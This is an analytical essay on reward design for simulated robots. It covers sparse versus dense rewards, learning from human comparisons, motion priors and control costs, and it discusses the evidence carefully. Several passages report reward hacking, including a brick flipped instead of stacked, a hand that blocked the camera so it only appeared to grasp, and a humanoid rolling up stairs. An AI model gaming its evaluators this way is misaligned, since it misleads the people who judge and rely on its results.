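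The suite also has an optional setting that displays the reward by changing the colours its models share. Tassa and colleagues describe the change as proportional to the reward, although the code uses the reward's fourth power to make high values easier to tell apart. A motionless walker on the run task, with a reward of one sixth, looks almost the same as one on the floor. At a reward of 0.58 the colour has moved 12% of the way to the highlight colour, and at 0.9 it has moved 66%.

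ManiSkill's adaptation of the open-source tolerance function includes a sigmoid type called "hyperbolic". Its value should be 1 at the edge of the desired range, but the formula gives 0.5, so the reward for a quantity halves as soon as it leaves the range. None of the four rewards above uses this type, but a new task might.

Changes to whole tasks are more common. The suite's designers ask people not to modify the tasks, but MotrixLab's *2D Walker Robot* ends an episode when the robot falls, even though it presents its task as the one from the Control Suite. This change restores the incentives that the original design had removed, so scores from this version are not comparable with scores from the suite.

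### What a single total hides

A walker can score 583 on the run task by running upright at 4 metres per second for the whole episode, or by standing still for half the episode and running at 8 metres per second for the other half. A walker that lies on the floor for the first 426 steps, then gets up and runs at full speed, also scores about 583. The first walker needs to run faster, the second to stand still less, and the third to get up sooner. Someone could tell them apart by watching the colours, but not from a learning curve.

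The common scale also makes different achievements look equal. One hundred points represent 1 metre per second for the cheetah, about the same for an upright walker on the run task, and 0.12 metres per second for the same walker on the walk task. An average across tasks therefore gives a tiny improvement in slow walking the same weight as a large one in running. A score between 0 and 1,000 shows how much of the available reward an agent collected, but readers need the task's reward function to know what the agent did to earn it.

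At each step, the environment returns only the product of the reward terms. To find out whether a humanoid lost points through posture, speed or effort, a researcher has to recalculate the terms from the simulation state. ManiSkill's humanoid code puts the height, uprightness and speed terms in separate functions, which makes them easier to record. But even a complete record of the height, uprightness, speed and effort terms at every step would not show which leg a walker had used, because none of them measures it.

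## Dense and sparse rewards for the same task, 2017 to 2026

In 2018, Tassa and colleagues tested three algorithms on the Control Suite's cart-pole and acrobot tasks, which come in pairs that differ only in whether the reward is dense or sparse.

Like TD3, DDPG learns by estimating the return from each action. A3C runs 32 copies of the agent in parallel and raises the probability of actions that turn out better than expected. D4PG extends DDPG with 32 parallel actors, each with a different amount of randomness in its actions. It also adds up rewards over five steps at a time, so a rare reward affects the estimates for earlier steps sooner.

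These are the average scores after 100 million training steps:

| Task | Reward | A3C | DDPG | D4PG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, balance | dense | 952 | 917 | 967 |
| Cart-pole, balance | sparse | 857 | 879 | 1,000 |
| Cart-pole, swing-up | dense | 558 | 522 | 846 |
| Cart-pole, swing-up | sparse | 180 | 4.5 | 808 |
| Acrobot, swing-up | dense | 42 | 15 | 298 |
| Acrobot, swing-up | sparse | 0.2 | 1.0 | 199 |

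The sparse reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, so the sparse score is the number of steps the agent spent at the goal. On the swing-up task with DDPG, the pole was at the goal for fewer than 5 steps in 1,000.

The balance task uses the same cart and pole, but the pole starts near upright instead of hanging down. DDPG scored 879 on the sparse version, so the sparse reward did harm mainly where the agent rarely reached the goal. In the balance task, the agent gets reward from the beginning and loses it when the pole falls, which gives it something to learn from. When the pole starts hanging down, the agent has to swing it all the way up by chance before it gets any reward.

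### Two scales that look alike

DDPG's scores of 522 and 4.5 measure different rewards, and even a single policy would score differently under them. The difference between the scores therefore doesn't measure how much worse DDPG's policy got.

Suppose a dense reward for a pole is (1 + the cosine of its angle)/2, like the walker's uprightness term, and a sparse reward gives 1 when the pole is within 30 degrees of upright. A pole spinning at constant speed then scores 500 on the dense scale and 167 on the sparse one. The suite's cart-pole rewards use different formulas, but their dense and sparse scores aren't directly comparable either. The sparse score can also be the higher of the two. D4PG's perfect 1,000 on sparse balancing doesn't mean that it balanced better than the policy that scored 967 on the dense version, because a sparse reward doesn't penalize small errors inside the target range.

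A proper comparison would score both policies with both rewards. Without those scores, comparing algorithms within the same row of the table is safer. D4PG scored 808 on the sparse swing-up task, so an agent can learn the task, and DDPG failed to learn it.

It was also temporary. Tassa and colleagues published a second set of scores, measured after 24 hours of training instead of a fixed number of steps. DDPG then averaged 591 on the sparse swing-up task and A3C averaged 753. Both still scored below 10 on the sparse acrobot task, while D4PG reached 416 on that task and 531 on the dense version. The 531 is probably close to the maximum because swinging the acrobot up takes so long.

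The type of observation also mattered. When D4PG learned from camera images, it scored 862 on the dense swing-up task after 100 million steps, slightly more than it did with direct measurements. On the sparse version, it scored only 482, with much more variation between runs.

### The brick that turned over

Stacking one Lego brick on another is harder than swinging up a pole because the agent has to do several things in order. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm with nine motors to do it in 7.5 seconds, or 150 steps. They used an extended version of DDPG and tried four rewards, each with ten agents:

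| Reward at each step | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 if the bricks are stacked, otherwise 0 | No progress |
| The same, plus 0.25 for holding the brick off the table | Slowly learned to grasp |
| The same, plus 0.125 for reaching the brick | Learned to grasp sooner, but not to stack |
| The same, plus terms that grow as the hand nears the brick and the brick nears its place | Learned to stack |

Several rewards went wrong before one worked. With one of them, the agent turned the brick upside down instead of stacking it. As Krakovna and colleagues describe it, the reward depended on the height of the brick's underside, which should be high when the brick sits on top of another. If both bricks are equally tall, flipping the brick raises its underside to about the same height as stacking would, and flipping is much easier.

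Popov and colleagues attribute the flip to a grasping reward calculated from the wrong reference point on the brick. They don't describe the correction, but their published reward counts a brick as grasped only when it is at least 3 centimetres above the table, which they say is possible only if the arm is holding it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller description of the goal, in which the brick's top face must be above its bottom face, which rules out the flip, and its bottom face must line up with the top of the other brick, which rules out holding the brick in the wrong place.

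In another case, the agent picked up the brick and did not put it down. Placing the brick meant losing the grasping reward for a moment before the stacking reward began. The cause is probably different from that of the flip, though the two look similar. Suppose holding earns a reward of 0.25 per step, stacking earns 1, and the transfer takes 5 steps without reward. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, holding the brick forever has a discounted return of 25 and stacking it has a return of 95, so the reward correctly ranks stacking higher.

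The difficulty comes from failed attempts. If the agent needs 20 steps to get hold of the brick again after dropping it, a failed attempt yields only about 20, compared with 25 for doing nothing. The agent gains from trying only if it succeeds more than about 6% of the time, which it probably doesn't early in training. Clinging to the brick was a local optimum, unlike flipping it, which exploited a mistake in the reward.

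Popov and colleagues also avoided shaping by starting episodes at random points along the path of a controller that could already stack, so the agent sometimes began with the brick nearly in place. With the sparse reward alone, all the agents learned the task within a million steps, less than an hour of experience on 16 robots. Starting only with the brick on the table or in the gripper was not enough.

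As in the cart-pole result, the agent learns from a sparse reward because it starts close to the goal. The drawback is that this requires a controller or a human demonstrator that can already do the task. The Control Suite uses a milder form of this method in its manipulator task, where one episode in ten starts with the object in the gripper or at the target.

### Learning from the wrong result

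Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, proposed a method that needs neither shaping nor a demonstrator. When an agent fails to reach its goal, the method treats the place the agent did reach as if it had been the goal.

An agent controls four switches, which start at 0000. It can flip one switch per step, and gets −1 for every step that doesn't produce the target, 1011. If it flips the first switch and then the second, it ends at 1100 and gets −1 for each step, so it learns almost nothing from them.

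The program now stores the same two steps a second time, with 1100 as the target. In this copy, the second step succeeds and gets a reward of 0. The agent's networks receive the target as well as the current state, so they learn from the copy that flipping the second switch is right when the row is 1000 and the target is 1100. After many such examples, the agent can learn to flip whichever switches differ from the target, and it can use this rule to reach 1011 even if it has never done so before.

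Changing the target afterwards is legitimate because the target affects what the agent does but not how the switches work. The learning algorithm must be able to use experience gathered while the agent was pursuing a different target. DDPG can do this, and so can DQN, the discrete-action algorithm that Andrychowicz and colleagues used here. DQN solved the problem with up to 13 switches (8,192 combinations) without relabelling, and easily handled 50 switches (about a million billion combinations) with it.

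Andrychowicz and colleagues acknowledge that a shaped reward that counts the wrong switches would also solve this puzzle. Their case for relabelling depends on robot tasks, where a good shaped reward is harder to define. A simulated arm had to push a box, slide a puck to a place beyond its reach, or lift a box to a point in the air. The reward depended only on whether the object was close enough to the target. Relabelling made training possible and worked better with this sparse reward than with shaped ones. For the lifting task, however, they started half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found that they could avoid this by sometimes placing the target on the table.

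Relabelling does not make the reward more specific about how the robot should move. The arm that learned to push the box also learned to roll it, which is fine if only the final position matters but not if the contents are fragile.

In 2018, Martin Riedmiller and colleagues introduced another approach based on auxiliary tasks. The agent learns several policies at once, each with its own simple reward, such as one for touching a brick, moving it or stacking it. A scheduler switches between these policies during an episode, and all of them learn from the shared experience. The touching policy may bring the hand to the brick often enough for the stacking policy to learn something useful.

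With ordinary shaping, the final policy is also trained to maximise the reward for touching the brick, and the guarantee of potential-based shaping usually doesn't apply. Here the stacking policy receives only the stacking reward, so a badly chosen auxiliary task cannot make flipping the brick score as well as stacking it, though it can waste training time.

### Faster learning or a better result

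These methods make sparse rewards usable, but an agent with a good dense reward might still learn a better policy. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested this with a simple alternative to shaping, a constant negative reward at every step until the agent reaches the goal and the episode ends. The agent maximises its undiscounted return by reaching the goal as quickly as possible.

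Agents with dense rewards learned faster, but agents with the constant penalty eventually performed better, even when measured by the dense reward.

That last result is odd, because no policy can outscore the best possible policy for the dense reward on that same reward. If training and testing used the same measure, the agents trained with dense rewards must have fallen short of the best policy, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that their rewards were misdesigned. The agents may have been stuck in local optima like the one that kept Popov's robot holding its brick.

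When a reward is mostly negative, as here, a fall should end the episode only if it carries its own penalty. Otherwise, the agent could stop the negative rewards sooner by falling than by reaching the goal.

On harder tasks, an agent may never get far enough for a better final result to matter. In *DrS*, Mu, Liu and Su (2024) compared several rewards for picking up objects, turning taps and opening cabinet doors. Agents whose reward increased only when the robot entered a new stage, such as grasping the door handle, had limited success within the training budget. Agents with hand-written dense rewards did much better.

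Those dense rewards took a lot of work to write. The one for cabinet doors had more than 100 lines of code and over 20 adjustable numbers, and took its designers more than a month. Other researchers have since used language models to write dense rewards. The stage reward needed two yes-or-no tests and seven lines of code. Mu and colleagues used such tests to train a network that separates successful attempts from failures, then used the network's output as a dense reward. On new objects, this learned reward worked about as well as the hand-written one for lifting objects and turning taps.

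Sparse rewards have loopholes as well. Mu and colleagues removed all single-door cabinets from their tests because a robot could open them by kicking the side of the door, and agents readily learned to do this from a sparse reward. Kicking the door open passes a test of whether the door is open, just as pulling the handle does.

### What would count as running?

It is difficult to write a sparse reward for a task like HalfCheetah or Walker2d because running is a movement over time, with no final state for the agent to reach. In a stacking task, by contrast, a single snapshot is enough to tell whether two bricks are stacked.

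If a designer rewarded the walker only while it was upright and moving at 8 metres per second, an untrained walker would almost never receive a reward. With a threshold of 1 metre per second, it could get the reward by diving forward. A reward for crossing a finish line has the same problem. An untrained walker will not reach a line 100 metres away, but it may cross a line 1 metre away by falling over.

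Mu and colleagues needed a definition of success when they tried their method on HalfCheetah. They used the 4,800-point threshold that comes with the task, counting an attempt as successful if the sum of its dense rewards exceeded it.

The cheetah receives 20 points per metre, minus the effort penalty, so it has to cover at least 240 to 270 metres in 50 seconds to succeed, an average of about 5 metres per second. The sparse reward contains no more information about gait than the dense reward it was derived from, so a cheetah that covers the distance on its back also succeeds.

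The sparse reward is also worse for learning. A policy that is still learning gets no reward for going faster until it is fast enough to pass the threshold. Even a cheetah that runs at a steady 10 metres per second, with negligible effort, needs 480 steps to collect 4,800 points. The joint angles and speeds don't show how many points the cheetah has so far, so the same movement can count as a success late in one episode but not in another. Three runs of the SAC algorithm with the sparse reward failed to produce a useful policy. On a cheetah with stiffer front legs, a dense reward that Mu and colleagues' method had learned from the same definition of success did about as well as the original reward.

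### Speed without posture

The other way to simplify a locomotion reward is to keep it dense but remove most of its terms. In *Bellman Meets Lyapunov*, Shah, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained the Control Suite's hopper and walker with a reward for forward speed and no term for height or uprightness, then scored the policies on the suite's full reward.

The bodies scooted along the ground. To prevent this without putting posture back into the reward, Shah and colleagues first trained agents on an intrinsic reward, which depends on how the body moves and not on any task. Their version, F-CIP, is higher in states where small disturbances would grow quickly if the motors did not respond. An upright pole falls after a push, while a hanging one returns to rest, so the reward is higher when the pole is upright. On a cart-pole, agents trained on F-CIP alone swung the pole up and kept it there.

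They trained the hopper and walker on F-CIP alone, then gradually added a reward for speed. They compared this with four older intrinsic rewards: ICM, APT, DIAYN and SMM. Agents trained on those rewards switched to the speed reward alone after the first phase. The full-reward score below is an average per step, so its maximum is 1.

| Training | Hopper score | Hopper speed (m/s) | Walker score | Walker speed (m/s) |
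|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 0.52 | 1.04 | 0.78 | 6.07 |
| F-CIP, then F-CIP and speed | 0.39 | 1.47 | 0.60 | 4.53 |
| Speed only | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 4.41 |
| ICM, then speed | 0.00 | 1.52 | 0.09 | 3.85 |
| APT, then speed | 0.00 | 1.63 | 0.10 | 3.38 |
| DIAYN, then speed | 0.00 | 1.22 | 0.08 | 3.29 |
| SMM, then speed | 0.00 | 1.12 | 0.09 | 4.53 |

The walker's scores were low because the suite's formula multiplies posture by speed. When the walker was rewarded only for speed, its torso was on average 0.46 metres above the ground. At that height and with the torso horizontal, a walker moving at 4.41 metres per second would score about 0.09, close to the 0.10 that Shah and colleagues measured. An upright walker at the same speed would score 0.63. The formula therefore works as intended here, since it gives scooting a score near zero.

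But the speed reward wasn't necessarily to blame for the walker's scooting. The walker trained on the full reward ran at 6.07 metres per second, faster than any of the scooting walkers, so it would also have scored higher on speed alone. Scooting was a local optimum, and the posture terms helped the agent avoid it.

For the hopper, by contrast, two of the policies that scooted were faster than any that hopped, although their lead over the F-CIP hopper is small compared with the variation between evaluations. Someone may yet train a faster policy that hops, but on this evidence a reward for speed alone does not favour hopping.

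The full reward also has a fault on this task, because it is 0 whenever the torso is below a required height, even if the hopper is hopping upright. The F-CIP hopper's average of 0.39 had a standard deviation of 0.38 because some of its policies crouched below that height, though Shah and colleagues report that all ten hopped upright. At 1.47 metres per second, a hopper that stayed high enough throughout would have scored about 0.73. Shah and colleagues suggest that the height limit may be too strict for fast hopping, which fits with the higher speed of their policies.

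All four older methods also began with a phase without a task reward, yet their agents scooted once speed was the only reward left, so the comparison does not show that such a phase is enough to produce an upright gait. F-CIP agents kept their intrinsic reward to the end of training, where it probably had much of the effect of a posture term. A fairer test would either remove F-CIP's intrinsic reward in the second phase or keep the older methods' intrinsic rewards in that phase too.

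F-CIP also let the hopper and walker score well by thrashing about, and free-swinging pendulums by spinning, unless their joints had extra damping. Shah and colleagues added damping to make these behaviors less rewarding, and acknowledge that they changed the bodies to fix a problem in the objective.

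## Full scores with an unwanted gait, from 2021

The Control Suite's full reward keeps a walker off the floor but has no term for the legs. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, trained the suite's walker on the standard reward and found that it reached the maximum score while walking on only one leg. They then trained another walker without that reward, by watching pairs of one-second clips and picking the better one each time. After 200 comparisons, this walker used both legs.

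The paper's other experiments include only one walker task, walk. If this experiment also used walk, the one-legged gait was among the best policies available rather than just a local optimum, because the task's reward stops rising at 1 metre per second.

### A reward learned from comparisons

PEBBLE replaces the hand-written formula with a neural network that outputs a reward between −1 and 1 at each step. Training the network requires a rule that connects rewards to people's choices. Lee and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model from 1952, which works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. If R₁ is the sum of the predicted rewards over one clip and R₂ the sum over another, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

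P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make people's choices as probable as possible by minimising −log P for each comparison, where P is the probability the network gave to the clip that the person chose. This loss is 0.31 if P is 73% and 1.31 if P is 27%.

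Suppose one clip shows a walker on one leg and another shows it on two, both upright and moving at 1 metre per second. Under the suite's formula, each earns 1 per step, or 50 over a 50-step clip, so the predicted probability that a person will choose either one is 50%. If people keep choosing the two-legged clip, the network has to give it a higher total. An extra 0.05 per step adds 2.5 over the clip, which is enough to raise the predicted probability of choosing it to 92%.

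Choices between clips of the same length can't show whether the average reward should be positive or negative, because adding the same amount to every reward raises both clips' totals equally. This would matter in a task where a fall ends the episode, but it makes no difference to the Control Suite's walker.

The agent first explores for 10,000 steps, with a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. Otherwise the first clips would show an untrained body twitching, and a judge would have little to choose between. Then a cycle repeats in which people compare a batch of clips, the program refits the reward network, and the policy learns from the new rewards. The program also recalculates the rewards for all the agent's stored experience, so that the policy doesn't learn from a mixture of old and new ones. To save the judges' time, it mostly picks pairs of clips for which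 it predicts a close to 50% chance that a judge will prefer either one.

### One walker of each kind

The finding rests on very little data. Lee and colleagues show one walker trained on the suite's reward and one trained on comparisons, and they don't report the number of runs for either. They also judged the comparisons themselves, so they knew which gait they wanted.

A single one-legged walker proves that a full score doesn't require two legs, which also follows from the formula. We can't infer from it how often training produces this gait or how reliably comparisons prevent it. Heess and colleagues' humanoids moved very differently from one random seed to another, so the second walker might have used both legs anyway. Its exploration phase may also have helped.

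A better test would train many walkers with PEBBLE, half of them judged by people and half by a program that applies the suite's formula, and then count how many in each group learned each gait. Lee and colleagues used such a program, called a scripted teacher, in their main experiments, but those experiments measured only the score. On three Control Suite tasks, with ten runs each, agents trained with 1,400 scripted comparisons reached the same score as agents that received the reward directly.

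Their other demonstrations make luck a less likely explanation for the two-legged walker. A four-legged body learned to wave a front leg after 200 comparisons, and the judges could choose which leg. A hopper learned to backflip after 50. Neither behaviour seems likely to have appeared without guidance from the comparisons.

### When the learned reward is wrong

The method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Researchers had learned rewards from comparisons before, but on much simpler tasks. On eight simulated-robot tasks, mostly from Gym, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched those trained on the real reward. However, each result using human comparisons comes from a single run, while the other results are averages of five.

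On the four-legged Ant, human judges did clearly better than a scripted teacher that applied the task's own reward. Christiano and colleagues had asked the judges to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this apparently guided learning better than the hand-written bonus for staying up.

They also removed early termination from these tasks, because ending the episode when the agent falls gives it information about the goal that no judge has provided. They instead added a penalty for falling to the hidden reward, and the agent had to learn about it from comparisons.

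Some of their agents learned behaviours for which no reward existed. A hopper learned to do repeated backflips after 900 comparisons, and HalfCheetah learned to move forward on one leg after 800. The one-legged gait that was the goal in 2017 was a fault to be removed in 2021. Comparisons can be used to teach or remove a gait because the judges choose which behaviour to favour.

Agents can exploit the learned reward too. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training. The reward network then captured only part of the real reward, because nobody had judged the behaviour that appeared later. In the Atari game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same movements in extremely long volleys. Collecting comparisons throughout training lets people see such behaviour and choose against it.

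More comparisons don't help if the judges are mistaken about what they see. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The reward network had probably learned the judges' preferences correctly, but those preferences were wrong. The team fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene as a visual cue.

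A walker seen from the side is easier to judge than a hand in front of a camera. But a one-second clip shows only about one stride at walking speed, so a judge could easily miss a limp that appears every few steps.

### Same score, different verdict

A humanoid has many more joints than the planar walker, so a simple reward leaves more of its movement unspecified. *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) compares score with human judgement on a simulated humanoid that has 56 controllable joints and is based on a model from the Control Suite's software.

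The study trained the humanoid with two methods. The first, TD-MPC2, is a general learning algorithm that predicts the effects of its actions and uses the predictions to plan. The second, a new method called Puppeteer, uses two TD-MPC2 agents. One chooses where the head, hands and feet should go, and the other, which has already learned from recordings of people, moves the joints to get them there. Both methods learned five courses, with a reward proportional to forward speed.

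Their returns were similar on four of the courses, and TD-MPC2 scored higher on the stairs. Then 46 students each watched ten pairs of clips, two pairs per course and about ten seconds per clip, and picked the motion that looked more "natural" and "human-like". These are their votes:

| Course | Puppeteer | Equal | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 90 | 2 | 0 |
| Hurdles | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| Walls | 89 | 2 | 1 |
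| Gaps | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| Stairs | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| All | 449 (97.6%) | 9 (2.0%) | 2 (0.4%) |

The main text gives 4% for "equal" and 0% for TD-MPC2, which doesn't match these counts. It also describes the preference as especially pronounced on the stairs, although the vote was least one-sided there.

All 460 votes concern the same ten pairs of clips, and each method had only three training runs per course. Asking more students would hardly change the result, but showing them other clips might. Unsurprisingly, a controller trained on human movement looks more human. Still, the study is good evidence that return doesn't measure naturalness, since the students almost unanimously preferred one controller even though the returns were similar.

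The reward favoured the less natural way of climbing stairs. TD-MPC2 learned to "roll" up the stairs and moved forward faster than Puppeteer, which walked. If the designer wanted walking, this looks like reward misdesign, although a faster walk that neither method found might score higher than the roll.

The episode was supposed to end when any part of the body except a foot touched the floor, so the rule presumably didn't cover every contact with the steps. Even so, TD-MPC2's behaviour became highly unrealistic without the rule.

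Students and researchers are convenient judges, but there are few of them. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a platform for collecting feedback from crowd workers, which supports Gym's Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah. The datasets cover 30 tasks and more than 15 million steps. Two rounds of filtering reduced the number of unreliable answers. Agents trained on this feedback performed about as well as those trained on carefully designed rewards.

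The platform also lets workers compare two clips on one attribute at a time. Yuan and colleagues mention speed, stride length and posture as attributes that matter in robot movement. A one-legged walker might tie with a two-legged one on speed but lose on stride, and the labels would record the reason for the preference. With a single overall choice, the reward network has to infer which of the many differences between the clips mattered.

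### Rewarding resemblance to recorded movement

A motion prior doesn't need a judge. It rewards the body for moving like a set of recordings, which can come from people wearing motion-capture markers or from an animator. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, introduced the version that most later work uses. The reward at each step is

reward = 0.5 × task reward + 0.5 × style reward

The task reward can be as simple as forward progress. The style reward comes from a network called a discriminator, which receives two successive poses and is trained to output 1 if they come from the recordings and −1 if they come from the simulated body. If D is its output, then

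style reward = 1 − (D − 1)²/4

with a minimum of 0. Motion that the discriminator takes for a recording (D = 1) earns 1, a score of 0 earns 0.75, and motion that it confidently identifies as simulated (D = −1) earns nothing.

This would break the tie between the two walkers. If both earn a full task reward of 1, but D is −1 for the one-legged gait and 0 for the two-legged one, their total rewards are 0.5 and 0.875. Because the formula adds the task and style rewards instead of multiplying them, a high value for one can still make up for a low value for the other. A figure that imitates the recordings perfectly but earns no task reward also gets 0.5.

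The discriminator keeps learning while the policy trains. Whenever the policy produces a movement that the discriminator misclassifies, that movement becomes a new training example of simulated motion. This is similar to collecting human comparisons throughout training instead of only at the start.

### What a motion prior costs

Peng and colleagues needed no labels on their recordings, but training took 100 to 300 million steps per policy, or about 30 to 140 hours on 16 processor cores. Puppeteer's lower-level agent learned from 836 clips in about 12 days on one graphics card, and training on each course then took about four more days. Some of Puppeteer's training data came from an earlier project that trained a separate policy for every clip. By comparison, Christiano and colleagues report that their contractors took three to five seconds per choice, so 200 human choices would take 10 to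 17 minutes.

The recordings also have to suit the body. People walking are easy to film, but no animal has a body like HalfCheetah's, and Peng and colleagues note that data can be scarce for non-human and fictional creatures. Even for a two-legged robot, someone has to adapt the human motion to the robot's joints and proportions.

Flores Alvarez, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Walk in Costume*, had this problem with Cosmo, a real 25-kilogram entertainment robot with a 4-kilogram head. Human recordings alone weren't enough for safe walking because they covered only a few fixed speeds and contained no information about the robot's dynamics. So the team added recordings of Cosmo walking under a conventional controller. Without these added recordings, the policy took rapid, ineffective steps and couldn't speed up smoothly from a standstill.

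They also kept hand-written reward terms for foot height and stumbling, because leaving either out produced faster steps and dangerously hard impacts. A motion prior can replace some reward design, but recordings of people contain no information about what would break this robot's shell.

The prior may also restrict what the body can learn. When Flores Alvarez and colleagues raised the weight on style from 0.4 to 0.9, Cosmo's motion became more like the recordings, but its safety score fell from 0.720 to 0.679. They describe this as a trade-off, but the drop could be noise, because the scores are averages over five random seeds with a spread of about 0.11.

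In *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot with 12 leg joints to walk, goose-step and climb stairs using a motion prior, and to run and jump without one. They argue that the prior would restrict the large, fast movements that running and jumping need, and that a strong prior would probably turn running into a fast walk.

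The paper's abstract claims that using the prior selectively works better than using it for every gait. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't demonstrate it, because it compares goose-stepping with the prior to jumping without it. The difference in results could come from the gaits themselves. A proper test would train the same running task with and without the prior.

Their walking reward also gives the prior little influence. The style term adds at most 0.06 per step, compared with 0.5 in Peng and colleagues' reward, and the robot also earns reward for following a hand-written pattern of hip and knee angles. So it is hard to tell how much of the walking gait comes from the human recordings.

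For the planar walker, a penalty on uneven use of the legs might be simpler than a motion prior. Peng and colleagues mention symmetry among the rules animators have long used to make movement more realistic. They warn that such rules often need careful balancing and may not suit every behaviour. A walker that hops with both feet together would also avoid the penalty.

### Does the gait matter?

The case for leaving style open is mostly implicit in how researchers use benchmarks. If every algorithm gets the same reward function, the return measures how well each one maximises it, however the body moves. Adding terms for gait would add more weights to tune and more ways for the reward to go wrong. The designer would also need to know the right gait, and the best one for a flat figure with six motors may not be human. Tassa and colleagues accepted humanoids that run backwards or sideways because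 this freedom makes exploration easier.

The opposing view is that a task called "walk" should measure walking. If a one-legged walker can get full marks, the score cannot measure any further progress towards the gait people want. The Puppeteer study calls TD-MPC2's rolling "reward hacking" and argues that researchers should evaluate policies on more than reward.

In one paper, Lee and colleagues use the Control Suite's reward as the "ground truth" for comparing PEBBLE with other algorithms, but also describe a walker that uses one leg as exploiting a misspecified reward. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because the two experiments use the score for different purposes.

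Leaving style open is reasonable when the question is which algorithm maximises a given reward function faster or further. Even then, the learning curves may reflect different gaits. If one leg is easier to coordinate than two, an algorithm that happens to find the one-legged gait could reach the top score sooner. The comparison of returns would be correct, but it wouldn't show that the faster algorithm is better at learning to walk.

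The style of movement matters when someone cites the score as evidence that an agent has learned to walk, or uses it to choose a controller for an animated character or a robot. An animator would reject the one-legged walker. On a robot, the same gait could put all the wear on one leg, and rolling up the stairs could destroy the machine. For these uses, the reward has to account for gait, or someone has to watch the agent move before relying on the score.

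A reward that ignores gait is a poor measure for research on learning from human feedback, even if the only aim is to rank algorithms. A scripted teacher that applies the suite's reward would rate clips of one-legged and two-legged gaits equally if both earned full marks. Experiments with that teacher can show how efficiently a method recovers the suite's reward, but not whether it would remove a gait that people dislike. Yuan and colleagues argue for human labels partly on these grounds, and cite earlier work in which scripted and human labels often disagreed.

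## Control costs, revised rewards and saturated tasks, 2021 to 2026

The Control Suite's walker can run every motor at full strength all the time without reducing its reward. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) tested policies that could only run motors at full strength.

### Full force or nothing

A typical policy network outputs a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) for each motor and draws the action from it. Seyde and colleagues replaced the Gaussian with a weighted coin flip between full force in one direction and full force in the other. Engineers call switching between these two extremes bang-bang control. A walker with six motors then has only 2⁶ = 64 possible actions.

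The comparison of bang-bang and ordinary policies covered eight Control Suite tasks, with four learning algorithms and four random seeds. The bang-bang policies mostly learned as well as the ordinary ones, even on the humanoid and a simulated dog. With bang-bang control, though, SAC did worse on the cart-pole tasks, and an algorithm that learns from images did badly at spinning an object with a finger. Four seeds are too few to rule out modest differences elsewhere.

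The ordinary policies often used extreme actions too, especially on the finger, walker and quadruped tasks. But large actions also take a body to more places, so bang-bang policies might have scored well because they explored better. To check this, Seyde and colleagues trained new Gaussian and bang-bang policies to copy a finished Gaussian policy, rounding its actions to the extremes for the bang-bang copies. The bang-bang copies did about as well as the Gaussian ones on every task they tried except the humanoid.

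Optimal control theory explains why the best action is usually at one of its limits. A motor's force enters the equations of motion linearly, so over a short step an action a, between −1 and 1, changes the future return by roughly k × a, where k depends on the state. The best action is therefore 1 when k is positive and −1 when k is negative. Intermediate actions are equally good only when k is 0.

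A quadratic control cost changes the quantity to maximise to

k × a − c × a²

which peaks at a = k/(2c), or at the nearest limit if that value is out of range. With k = 0.3 and c = 1, the best action is a gentle 0.15. With the coefficient of 0.001 from Gym's Walker2d, full force remains best whenever k is at least 0.002. A control cost can therefore be present in the formula and make almost no difference to the best policy. A penalty on the absolute size of the action gives a third pattern, in which each motor is either off or at full force.

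Constant switching can wear out a real robot and make it unstable. Seyde and colleagues tested stability in simulation by changing the bodies' mass, shape and friction, and by making sensor readings late, missing or noisy. Bang-bang and Gaussian policies were about equally robust, perhaps because a heavy body smooths out abrupt forces. The tests didn't address wear, the main practical objection, because the simulated motors don't wear out.

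### When effort has a price

Some tasks already penalise effort. On the cart-pole swing-up, a bang-bang policy can balance the pole, but it keeps losing reward for using full force when almost none is needed. The Control Suite's humanoid reward falls by a fifth at full effort, so a bang-bang policy can't score more than 800 however well the humanoid walks.

Seyde and colleagues also added their own penalties. In one experiment, they made the rewards for three tasks sparse and subtracted half the average squared action at every step. The Gaussian agents stopped exploring for the reward and learned to keep their actions small, ending with returns of about 0, while the bang-bang agents solved the tasks.

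This happened because a bang-bang agent receives the same penalty of 0.5 per step whatever it does. In an episode of fixed length, the penalty lowers every policy's return by the same 500 points, so it doesn't encourage the agent to move less. A Gaussian agent can avoid the penalty by barely moving. Walking efficiently would bring a much higher return, but an agent that has never found the reward can't learn this from its experience, so inactivity is a local optimum.

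With dense rewards, the penalties worked more or less as intended. Seyde and colleagues penalised walkers and quadrupeds for large actions, for abrupt changes between successive actions, or for both. The actions became smaller and smoother, but the gaits were only slightly more robust, and the quadruped scored lower on the original reward. They warn that naive penalties may force agents into suboptimal behaviour. The lower score alone doesn't show that this happened, because the quadruped was trained to maximise the reward with penalties included, and a robot's owner might accept some loss of speed for smoother movement.

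### What one coefficient changes

Many locomotion rewards have the form

reward = speed − α × (the sum of the squared actions)

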